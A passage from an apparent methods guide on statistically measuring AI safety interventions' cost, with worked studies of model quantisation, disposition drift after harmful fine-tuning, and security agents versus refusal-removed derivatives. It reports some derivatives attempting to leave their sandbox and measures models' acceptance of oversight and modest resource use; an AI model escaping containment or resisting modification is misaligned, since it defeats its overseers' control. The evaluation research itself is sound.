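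Suppose an arm succeeds on 29 of 30 tasks. The usual formula gives an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%, which includes impossible values. A Wilson interval contains every true rate for which 29 successes would be unsurprising, given the standard error that rate implies. It runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. A Bayesian interval that starts with all success rates equally likely runs from 83.3% to 99.2%. Either is a sound choice for one arm's success rate or refusal rate.

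For a paired comparison with one pass-or-fail run per task, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models both arms together. The method draws many candidate values for the two success rates and the correlation between the arms, then weights each candidate by how well it fits the observed results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates. In the team's simulations with few tasks, this interval had nearly the right coverage, while the coverage of the bell-curve and bootstrap intervals was far too low.

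Those simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same distribution it assumes. With other distributions, the method generally still did at least as well as the usual intervals. It needs adapting when each task has several runs, and a t interval on the task averages is then simpler.

Having few clusters causes a similar problem, because the sample contains little information about how clusters differ. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole sources. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Widening ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from pilot data brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

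### Rare events

A safety evaluation may count events that hardly ever happen, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone. If none occur in N independent runs, the largest rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/N. With 150 runs and no unsafe action, the true rate could still be about 2%. An agent with that rate would complete 150 runs without incident one time in 20.

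If the 150 runs are five attempts at each of 30 tasks, they may not be independent. If the agent behaves the same way on every attempt at a task, the runs provide only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. The effective number of observations is usually between 30 and 150. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 150 runs count as about 50 and the limit is about 6%.

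Comparing two arms on a rare event takes even more data. If one arm has no unsafe actions, the other needs at least six for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, assuming equal numbers of independent runs. If the true rate in that second arm is 2%, an 80% chance of seeing at least six requires about 400 runs per arm. An evaluation of 150 runs could easily find no significant difference between a safeguard that prevents every unsafe action and no safeguard.

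### Why significant results from small tests are too large

A small test can detect only large differences, so any difference it detects will look large. With Miller's variances, the design with 30 tasks and five runs each has a standard error of 7.7 points, so only observed differences beyond about 15 points are significant. If the true loss is 5 points, the test finds a significant difference about 10% of the time. The significant losses average about 19 points, almost four times the true value. About one in 20 significant results shows a gain, even though the intervention causes a loss.

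The exaggeration comes from selecting which results to report. If the evaluator reported every result from this design, the average would be correct. But an evaluator who publishes only significant losses, or who tries several benchmarks and highlights the worst, will overstate the safety tax. A later team that bases its sample size on the published 19 points will also run far too few tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision, because gaps chosen after seeing the data look larger than they are.

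Large reported effects do shrink on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated three OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics benchmarks from a form of reinforcement learning. On AIME'24, the three scored 28.9% to 31.3%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Differences in the baseline or the software may have contributed more to the shrinkage than the selection of lucky runs, because the original evaluation averaged 32 answers per problem.

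### Adding runs until a result appears

Running every task once more and testing again after finding p = 0.08 inflates false positives, just as adding tasks does. If the intervention has no effect and the evaluator tests after each round of runs, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14% with up to five rounds and about 19% with up to ten. With no limit on the number of rounds, a false positive is certain eventually.

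A sequential design allows repeated testing by fixing the number of tests and a stricter threshold beforehand. For five equally spaced tests, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The evaluator can stop early if the loss is large, which may save many expensive agent runs, but the maximum sample must be 20–25% larger to keep the same power. Estimates from studies that stop early still tend to be too large, because stopping is more likely when chance has inflated the early estimate.

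Without such a plan, the evaluator should report the original result and treat the additional runs as exploratory. A safer reason to collect more data is that the interval is too wide. If the evaluator sets a target width in advance and adds runs until the interval reaches it, the decision to stop depends much less on whether the results favour one arm.

### Repeated runs and repeated training

All the calculations so far concern two particular models, each with fixed weights. Running these models again shows how much their answers vary, but not how much the performance loss would change if the developer repeated the safety training, which is partly random. The "seeds" in Hochlehnert's study control randomness in the answers, not in the training.

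Performance can vary considerably between training runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and found substantial differences in performance. Wang also lists training seeds as a source of noise that repeated answers from the same model do not reveal.

The number of trained pairs needed depends on the claim. A customer choosing between two published models needs to know only how those models perform, so one pair is enough. The claim that a training method causes a 5-point loss is about all the models the method might produce, so each trained pair counts as one observation. If the true loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single pair cannot give a minimum detectable effect below 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 points, however many tasks the models attempt.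 Five pairs would lower that minimum to about 5 points, after allowing for a standard deviation estimated from only five values. A two-sided sign-flip test on pairs needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05.

Each new pair of sibling models requires training both siblings again with a fresh seed. For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator can repeat the safety training from the same starting checkpoint, but the conclusion then applies only to that starting model.

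Training several different starting models can partly substitute for repeating the training of each one. The three reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested all lost between 15 and 23 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal training, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. The same models lost between 1 and 8 points after SafeChain training. Random variation between training runs could account for much of that spread, and only training each model repeatedly could show how much.

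## Checking the comparison with null tests, known effects and equivalence bounds

A fault in the serving stack or the scoring can create or hide a difference, however many tasks an evaluation has. Evaluators can look for these faults by including comparisons whose results they already know. In a null test, they compare the unmodified model with itself, which should show no difference. They can also add an arm with a known loss and check that the evaluation detects it. If the main comparison shows no significant difference, they can use an equivalence bound to check whether the data rule out a loss large enough to matter.

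Kaplan used all three checks to study methods that make models cheaper to run. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 for explanations in Chinese, 60 short programming tasks, 40 arithmetic problems, and 40 hard problems in mathematics and programming. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 (broken) to 7 (excellent), with no information about which arm it came from.

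### Comparing the model with itself

The unmodified model answered every prompt twice. The second set of answers scored 0.05 points lower on average than the first (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08), which gives no sign of a fault in the judging or the analysis.

The repeated answers also show that most of the noise comes from variation between answers rather than from the judge. The difference in rating between two answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94. When the judge rated the same answer twice, the standard deviation of a single rating was only 0.26. Adding prompts would therefore narrow the intervals, but using a more consistent judge would barely do so. Kaplan compared every modified arm with the average of the two unmodified answers to reduce the effect of one unusually poor answer.

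Passing this test doesn't show that the judge is any good. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass. So would a judge with a strong preference for long answers, since both sets come from the same model and have the same expected length.

The test also misses faults in software that only the modified arms use. To catch these, Kaplan added a second null test based on speculative decoding, in which a quantised copy of the model drafts several tokens at a time and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as text from the full model alone, apart from small rounding errors, so a clear difference would suggest a fault in the code. This check found two defects during development, and in the final run the difference was +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16).

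On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same null test gave a difference of −0.14 points (−0.27 to −0.01). The deficit was concentrated in the hard problems, where answers averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. Kaplan could not find the cause. If another arm using the same code had lost 0.14 points, it would have been hard to tell whether the modification or the code caused the loss.

An evaluator can run similar checks for safety interventions, either by running a filter with its threshold set so that it never blocks anything or by loading the official model's weights on the server intended for the derivative. In both cases, the results should match those of the ordinary official model.

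### Detecting a known loss

For the known effects, Kaplan used two forms of early exit, which saves time by computing only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers for each token. Earlier experiments had measured losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points, which Kaplan recorded as predictions. The new losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. The evaluation detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the predictions were only a little over half the measured values.

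Kaplan attributes the mismatch to two changes. The earlier experiments always took the most likely token, while the new ones sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The new prompts also included the hard problems, on which the two arms lost 2.54 and 3.29 points. A loss measured under one set of conditions is therefore a poor reference for losses measured under another.

Both losses were also several times larger than the 0.3 points that Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference of practical interest. They show that the evaluation can detect severe damage, but not that it can detect a loss close to 0.3 points. A milder handicap would be a more demanding check. For example, an evaluator interested in losses of 3 percentage points could shorten one arm's reasoning limit until that arm loses about 3 points on a separate set of tasks, then test whether the main evaluation detects the loss.

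### From "no significant difference" to equivalence

A non-significant result may mean that the intervention has little effect or that the test was too small to find one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to tell these apart with two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses a bound Δ, the largest difference that would be negligible. One test asks whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and the other whether they rule out +Δ or higher:

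(d̄ + Δ) / SE > t and (d̄ − Δ) / SE < −t

Here d̄ is the mean paired difference, SE is its standard error, and t is the one-sided 5% threshold, which is 1.645 for large samples. If both conditions hold, the evaluator can declare the arms equivalent within the bound. The two conditions hold together exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because it leaves 5% beyond each end, and a true difference can lie beyond only one bound.

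Four invented results, in percentage points, show the possible outcomes with a 3-point bound:

| Mean loss | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.0 | −6.8 to +8.8 | −5.6 to +7.6 | Undetermined |
| +1 | 0.9 | −0.8 to +2.8 | −0.5 to +2.5 | Equivalent; no significant loss |
| +1 | 0.4 | +0.2 to +1.8 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Equivalent, with a small but significant loss |
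| +6 | 2.0 | +2.1 to +9.9 | +2.7 to +9.3 | Significant loss; equivalence not shown |

The top two rows have the same average loss, which is not significant in either case. But the wide interval is compatible with a loss of more than 7 points, while the narrow one rules out a loss of 3. The serving-code null test on Llama belongs with the third row, because its difference was significantly below zero but within Kaplan's 0.3-point bound.

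An evaluator who doesn't mind if a safety intervention improves performance can run just the test against +Δ. This non-inferiority test requires only that the upper end of the 90% interval fall below +Δ.

The choice of bound can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differed in how they route text through specialised sub-networks. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a bound of 0.02 on the difference in prediction error, and all ten were with a bound of 0.03. The study also tested a different kind of router as a control, to show that the measurement could detect a real difference. The 90% interval for that difference ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so the control would also have counted as equivalent under a bound of 0.05, which the study also reports.

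Evaluators should therefore fix the bound before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on a practical requirement, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. Without such a requirement, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is easy to apply, but it gives small studies wide bounds, so evaluators could report equivalence despite a large loss in performance.

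Another option, used in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), is to report the tightest bound the data support, which is the size of the observed difference plus t standard errors. For the earlier example with ten tasks and a 22-point loss, this bound is 22 + 1.833 × 9.64, or about 40 points.

Showing equivalence takes somewhat more tasks than detecting a difference of the same size. For pass-or-fail scores with one run per arm, and a true difference of zero, the number of tasks is

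n = (z(α) + z(β/2))² × flip rate / Δ²

where z(α) is 1.645 and z(β/2) is 1.28 for 80% power. The formula halves β because the test can fail at either bound. With a flip rate of 10% and a 3-point bound, it gives 952 tasks. If the intervention really costs 1 point, the evaluator needs about 1,550, because the true value is closer to the bound.

Singh's tables of required sample sizes use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives only about 60% power. One example compares two 4-bit versions of a model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The versions differed by 0.58 points, with a flip rate of 17.66%. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, but doing so with 80% power would take about 3,780.

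### Losses that a pooled score can hide

Kaplan applied the 0.3-point bound to quantised versions of both models. The table shows each version's average rating minus the full-precision model's, so a negative number means the quantised version was rated lower.

| Subject | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English explanations | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
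| Short programs | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Chinese explanations | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Hard problems | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
| All prompts | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

Across all prompts, the 95% intervals were −0.10 to +0.12 for 4-bit Qwen and −0.24 to +0.04 for 4-bit Llama, so both models were equivalent to their originals. The 3-bit models were clearly worse. Objective checks on Qwen's hard problems were consistent with this. The full-precision model solved 19 and 15 of the 27 mathematics problems in its two runs, compared with 18 for the 4-bit model and 12 for the 3-bit model.

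Kaplan concludes that 4-bit quantisation was indistinguishable from full precision in every subject, at a resolution of 0.3 points. The results by subject don't fully support this. The 95% interval for Qwen on Chinese explanations runs from −0.42 to +0.10, and even the 90% interval extends below −0.3. On hard problems, the interval extends above +0.3. No significant loss appeared in either subject, but 40 prompts were too few to show equivalence.

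The 3-bit results show how a pooled score can hide a loss on one kind of task. Qwen lost 1.11 points on hard problems but almost nothing on arithmetic, where the full-precision model already had the top rating on every prompt. If the test had contained 200 arithmetic prompts and 20 hard ones, the average change would have been −0.18 points, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.26 to −0.10, and the 3-bit model would have passed as equivalent. A safety intervention that harms only security work could also pass if most tasks concern something else. If a loss in one subject would matter, the evaluator should set a bound for that subject and include enough tasks to test it.

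### Changes in disposition

Kaplan (2026) used similar checks in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to test whether further training changes how a model tends to behave. The study measures disposition, not task performance, so it does not estimate a safety tax.

It used three sets of questions. Thirty questions on self-interest tested whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task requires. Thirty on oversight tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions came in six wordings, which the analysis treated as a cluster. The third set was 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another AI model labelled each answer as aligned or not aligned.

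To create changes of different sizes, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training for each copy. The "dose" is the share of training answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The remaining answers were correct. The 0% copy, trained only on correct advice, served as the control modification.

Each version of a model also answered every question twice, as a null test. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

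Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The Llama model has no such setting. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points relative to the 0% copy:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
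| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the 75% copy of Qwen looked almost the same as the control. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, which supports an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. The comparison used different servers, which could add as much as about 3 points of variation that the interval doesn't include. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. The equivalence result was valid for the setting Kaplan tested but would have been badly wrong as a claim about the weights.

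The medical answers followed the same pattern. On questions not used in training, the 75% copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

In a separate experiment, allowing the 75% copy 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of its shift on self-interest, reducing it from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to reduce the shift, but by less, and that result is uncertain. The model reasoned towards a misaligned answer and then gave an aligned one in only 6 of 349 replies.

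Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its behaviour after reasoning. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. Part of the result is a ceiling effect, because reasoning raised the control's share of aligned answers from 84% to as much as 97%, which left less room for copies to differ. But a ceiling effect can't fully explain why a 30-point gap almost disappeared.

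A safety tax could also depend on the reasoning setting, although this study does not test that. An evaluator who expects people to use a model in both settings should run both arms in each setting and report the two differences separately.

### Why derivatives need a control modification

The control, a copy trained on correct advice, also refused fewer harmful requests than the unmodified model. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87.1% of them, the control 78.6% and the 100% copy 62.3%. A reader who compared only the unmodified model with the 100% copy would attribute the whole 24.8-point drop to harmful advice, but 8.5 points of it also appeared after training on correct advice. That 8.5-point drop is within the noise, though the control's drop was larger in other conditions, at 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 19 points for Llama. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons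 and labels them exploratory.

With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen almost never used up its 8,000-token limit before answering, but the control did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the 100% copy on 40%. Most of the increase therefore came from the additional training, not the harmful advice. Both copies would lose points in an evaluation that counts unfinished answers as failures.

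Refusal-reduced derivatives have the same problem. Reducing refusals may have made Fafuła's derivatives more optimistic, for instance, but any alteration of that size might have had a similar effect.

To separate these explanations, a study needs a control copy of the model with an alteration of similar size but no safety content. If the derivative was trained on examples of answered requests, the control could be trained on the same number of ordinary examples, with answers of similar length and the same training settings. If the derivative's weights were edited directly, the evaluator could make an unrelated change of the same size to the same parts of the model.

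Suppose the official model solves 60% of a set of tasks, the derivative 57% and the control 55%. The derivative scores 3 points lower than the official model, but the control lost 5 points without any change aimed at refusals. This suggests that reducing refusals gained about 2 points and that side effects hid the gain.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the two alterations match. Changes of the same size can do different amounts of damage, so it is safer to make several controls and see how much their scores vary. The evaluator should also count refusals in each control, because training on harmless examples can itself weaken refusals, as Kaplan's results show. Subtracting such a control would remove part of the effect under study.

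### When a judge's bias cancels

Both of Kaplan's studies rely on AI judges, which may be biased. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates both versions, provided that they affect both equally, and cites the null test as direct evidence. The biases do cancel under that condition, but the null test cannot show that the condition holds for two different models, because it compares two sets of answers from the same model and any bias affects both sets equally by design.

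Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for what remains when the biases differ. For one arm, let p be the true success rate, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is too high by

b = f(1 − p) − mp

and the judged difference between two arms is the true difference plus the difference between their values of b.

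A judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose an intervention lowers the true success rate from 60% to 50%. The judge would pass 66% of answers without the intervention and 60% with it, a loss of 6 points instead of 10. Because the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the difference keeps its sign but shrinks. This makes equivalence too easy to declare, since a judged loss of 3 points would correspond to a true loss of 5.

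Unequal error rates can distort the comparison more. Safety training may make wrong answers more polite or more cautious, and the judge may accept them more often as a result. If it accepted 40% of the wrong answers from the safety-trained arm, the measured loss would fall to 1 point. Above 42%, the safety-trained arm would appear better.

Crayton found a large distortion in a study of how models respond to questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented film. An automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Based on its labels, a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge appeared to raise the rate of such claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral message. When a second AI model labelled the same answers, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The second model's labels aren't ground truth either,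 but the automatic scorer had a high overall F1 of 0.916, so the disagreement shows that a good overall score doesn't validate a comparison.

Coding tasks provide a firmer reference, because software tests can check the answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used three AI judges to compare 20 pairs of coding agents, mostly successive versions, on 250 software-repair tasks. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two agents. In eight, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the software tests could not confirm. The judges also accepted more of the failed repairs when they came from more capable agents. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a habit that had no effect on success.

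Adjusting one arm's score with judge error rates measured on the other arm can make the comparison less accurate. When Li did this with error rates from the older version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a correction may not hold equally well for different models. Even error rates measured separately for each arm may be too imprecise. In another of Crayton's comparisons, correcting with separate rates gave a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

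A better check is to draw a random sample of tasks and score both arms' answers using software tests or people who don't know which arm produced each answer. Subtracting the judge's scores from these reference scores shows whether the judge's errors favour one arm. Once the reference scores are available, the judge's scores may add little precision. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, including the judge's scores for the unlabelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

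## A complete example with security agents

In May 2026, David and Gervais published a study of how safety training changes what a model achieves as a security agent on authorised work. They compared four official models with derivatives modified to refuse less. In two of the four pairs, the derivative completed far more tasks than the official model. The study's control tasks undermine the obvious explanation that safety training holds the official models back on security work.

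### The design

Two pairs use Google's Gemma 4 models, the 31B and the 26B A4B, each with a derivative from the third party TrevorJS. The 26B A4B uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The other two pairs use Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with derivatives labeled "abliterated".

Each of the 30 security tasks concerns a small local program or report with a known fault. There are six tasks in each of five classes:

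- find the fault;
- check whether the program can actually reach it;
- produce redacted evidence that it can be triggered inside the sandbox (an isolated workspace);
- confirm that a corrected version blocks it;
- write a report that would help a developer repair it.

No task involves a third party's system. A controller program copies the files into a temporary workspace, sends the task to the model, runs the permitted commands the model requests and returns their output. The run ends when the model submits its final answer or reaches its limit on time or model calls. Both arms of a pair get the same tools, limits, sampling settings and five seeds. Fixed rules determine whether a run succeeded, so no AI judge affects the main result.

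David and Gervais also score each answer from 0 to 5 on how well it is grounded in the files. A run earns one point each for reading the expected file, naming it, naming the expected function or other symbol, naming the type of problem, and citing local evidence. The software only looks for fixed strings, so a high grounding score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Each arm attempted 30 tasks with five seeds, which gives 150 runs per arm and 1,200 across the eight arms of the four pairs. The official Gemma 31B also attempted every task under two other prompts, which added 300 runs and brought the total to 1,500. One prompt stated that the work was authorised and defensive, and the other was a fixed text meant to reduce refusals.

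As controls, every pair attempted 20 ordinary programming tasks with the same controller and seeds, which added 800 runs. Twelve were small jobs such as finding a parsing error or diagnosing a failed test, and eight were short repairs in the style of the public benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

The analysis plan sets four conditions for claiming that safety training specifically harms security work:

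1. The derivative succeeds more often than the official model on paired runs.
2. The official model refuses or suppresses more actions, or leaves out more of the security work.
3. The losses occur during necessary security steps, not because of general problems with planning or tools.
4. Ordinary coding tasks don't show a comparable gap.

### Results for the four pairs

The table gives successes out of 150 runs per arm, with paired differences in percentage points.

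| Pair | Official | Derivative | Paired difference | Grounding, official | Grounding, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 1 (0.7%) | 21 (14.0%) | +13.3 | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 26B | 0 (0.0%) | 16 (10.7%) | +10.7 | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen 7B | 8 (5.3%) | 3 (2.0%) | −3.3 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 8B | 5 (3.3%) | 0 (0.0%) | −3.3 | 2.80 | 0.21 |

Only the Gemma pairs meet the first condition. The Qwen models read the expected files in every run and had almost the same grounding scores, so the alteration made little visible difference to how they worked. Llama's derivative mostly failed to use the tools, and a tool problem was the main cause of failure in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model. Its low score is therefore better evidence of damage, or of a fault in how it was served, than of any benefit from safety training.

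Success was rare in every arm. None of the models solved any of the 12 tasks that required triggering a fault or verifying a correction, so those tasks could not show a difference between them. The Gemma derivatives' gains all came from the other 18 tasks.

Some derivatives also had unsafe runs, in which the model tried to leave the sandbox or otherwise broke the containment rules. The rate was 5.3% for Gemma 26B's derivative, 3.3% for Llama's, and zero for the Qwen and Gemma 31B derivatives. Under the study's plan, a pair shows a trade-off if its derivative succeeds more often but also acts unsafely more often, as Gemma 26B's did.

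### How few tasks supplied the successes

The task counts in this part are rough estimates of how many tasks produced the Gemma gaps, inferred from the published totals and p-values. The saved records of each run could confirm them.

For Gemma 26B, David and Gervais report p = 0.00003 from McNemar's test over runs and p = 0.0315 from a sign-flip test over tasks. The official model never succeeded, so every non-zero difference favours the derivative, and the task-level p-value is the smallest possible, 2/2ᵏ, where k is the number of tasks on which the two models differ. The reported value matches k = 6, which implies that all 16 successes came from six tasks and that the derivative failed every run of the other 24.

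If it had also failed one of those six every time, the p-value would have risen to 0.063. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Treating the 150 pairs of runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while working from task averages gives 4.0 to 5.0 points, depending on how the 16 successes fall across the six tasks. With task averages, the 95% t interval starts between 0.5 and 2.4 points and ends between 19 and 21.

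For Gemma 31B, the run-level p-value of 0.000011 matches a split of 21 to 1, so the official model's only success came on a seed where the derivative failed the same task. The task-level p-value is 0.0236. If the derivative had done at least as well as the official model on every task, this p-value would equal 2/2ᵏ for some whole number k, such as 0.031 or 0.016. The reported value instead fits eight or nine tasks with different scores, with the official model ahead on one of them. The derivative would then have solved seven or eight of the 30 tasks at least once.

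The eight short repairs in the coding control show most clearly how little repeated runs can add. Gemma 31B's derivative succeeded in 15 of 40 runs and the official model in none, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. McNemar's test would give p = 0.00006 if each run were treated as a separate pair. The reported task-level p-value is 0.25, which equals 2/2³, so only three tasks differed. Three tasks with five runs each can supply at most 15 successes, so the derivative must have solved those three in every run and the other five in none. Each task's result was therefore the same across all five seeds, and running each task once per model would have given the same success rates.

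| Comparison | Successes, derivative to official | p over runs | p over tasks | Tasks that differed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B, security | 21 to 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0236 | 8 or 9 |
| Gemma 26B, security | 16 to 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0315 | 6 |
| Gemma 31B, short repairs | 15 to 0 | 0.00006 (calculated) | 0.25 | 3 |
| Qwen 7B, security | 3 to 8 | 0.18 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Llama 8B, security | 0 to 5 | 0.06 (calculated) | Not reported | At most 5 |

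The p-values for the two Gemma security results remain slightly below 0.05 at the task level. Holm's correction for all four pairs would raise both to about 0.09. The Gemma results come first in Holm's ordering because the counts for Qwen and Llama cannot produce a task-level p-value below 0.06. The correction matters less for someone who treats Gemma 31B as the main comparison, as David and Gervais do. The second Gemma pair adds less evidence than a fresh replication would, because both pairs use the same tasks and controller, and the same author made both derivatives.

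### The gap on ordinary coding tasks

The performance gaps between the official and derivative Gemma models are larger on ordinary programming than on security work. If safety training had lowered performance only on security work, the two versions should do about equally well on ordinary programming.

| Test set | Official | Derivative | Gap in success (points) | Gap in grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
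| Gemma 31B, security | 0.7% | 14.0% | +13.3 | +0.64 |
| Gemma 31B, small coding jobs | 0.0% | 40.0% | +40.0 | +1.94 |
| Gemma 31B, short repairs | 0.0% | 37.5% | +37.5 | +1.55 |
| Gemma 26B, security | 0.0% | 10.7% | +10.7 | +2.48 |
| Gemma 26B, small coding jobs | 0.0% | 51.7% | +51.7 | +3.05 |
| Gemma 26B, short repairs | 0.0% | 25.0% | +25.0 | +1.68 |

For Gemma 31B, the difference on the short repairs alone could be due to chance (p = 0.25), but the difference across all 20 control tasks is very unlikely to be. Its derivative succeeded in 24 of 60 runs on the small coding jobs, and those successes must come from at least five different tasks. With the three repairs it solved, at least eight tasks differed, all in the same direction, so the p-value over all the control tasks is at most 0.008.

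Subtracting the control gap from the security gap to estimate a safety-specific effect gives 13.3 − 40.0 = −26.7 points with the small coding jobs as the control and 13.3 − 37.5 = −24.2 points with the short repairs. The official model scored at or near zero everywhere, so each gap is almost the same as the derivative's own success rate. The differences are negative because the security tasks were harder for the derivative, so they do not show that safety training helped with security. Leaving out the two classes that no model solved raises the security gap to 22.2 points, still well below the gaps on ordinary coding.

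Because scores cannot fall below zero, the official model's score of zero could also hide any extra loss that safety training caused on security tasks. Grounding scores leave more room for a difference to appear. The grounding gap averages 1.78 for Gemma 31B and 2.50 for Gemma 26B over the 100 control runs per arm, compared with 0.64 and 2.48 on security tasks. Neither model shows an extra deficit on security tasks, although the tasks differ and the measure is crude.

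David and Gervais recorded no refusals or suppressed actions in any of the Gemma 31B security runs. Safety training could in principle make an agent vaguer without making it refuse, and the second condition allows for this by counting omissions. The official model did name the expected symbol less often than the derivative, with an average score of 0.41 out of 1 against 0.81. But it was also worse grounded when it looked for an ordinary parsing error, so the security subject is unlikely to be why it was vague.

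The prompt experiments also provide no evidence that the official model failed because it lacked permission. It succeeded in none of 150 runs with the authorisation prompt and one of 150 with the prompt meant to reduce refusals. Three other wordings of the authorisation, tested on ten tasks, produced no successes either. These results are fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because a model that can't complete ordinary coding tasks in the same set-up might fail the security tasks even when it tries to complete them.

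The third condition depends on labels for why each run failed. To check them, two AI reviewers independently labelled 120 Gemma runs without knowing which arm had produced them. They agreed with each other about success in 93% of cases and about refusal in all of them. But one reviewer's main failure labels matched the original ones in only 37% of cases and the other's in 47%, so the labels aren't reliable evidence of where in a task an arm went wrong. For the hardest tasks, the reviewers agreed on the type of failure 35% of the time. The paper's text reports this figure as a kappa of 0.35, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the paper's table gives it as 0.21.

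David and Gervais conclude that the Gemma results fail the fourth condition and do not show a security-specific effect. They attribute the gap to a broader difference in grounding and capability under this controller, and call the derivatives "empirical probes" rather than clean counterfactuals. They also decline to pool the four pairs or to recommend deploying derivatives. These limits are sound, but the word "capability" may still give the derivatives too much credit, because the official models did worse than their known abilities suggest.

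### What may be unmatched

The official Gemma 31B solved none of its 100 ordinary coding runs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, it scores 80.0% on LiveCodeBench's competitive programming problems and 86.4% on the retail part of τ2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service. The 26B model, which also solved none of its coding runs, scores 77.1% and 85.5%. These are the developer's own figures, from different tasks and with reasoning switched on, but a model that scores 80% on competitive programming should manage at least some short repairs.

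Other families have the same problem as Gemma. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) lists a HumanEval score of 88.4% for the official Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but the model succeeded in only one of 40 runs on the repairs modelled on that benchmark. Across all four families, the official models solved two of 400 control runs. Most models evidently had trouble with the controller or the rules for success, which the Gemma derivatives handled much better. The controls therefore provide almost no information about Qwen and Llama, whose derivatives also scored near zero.

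The tool format is one suspect, since the official models in the pilot runs kept listing the same files and sending malformed commands. David and Gervais measured its effect by running ten security tasks with Gemma 31B under both the strict controller and the repairing one used in the main runs, with 50 runs in each cell:

| Controller | Official, successes | Official, tool failures | Derivative, successes | Derivative, tool failures |
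|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
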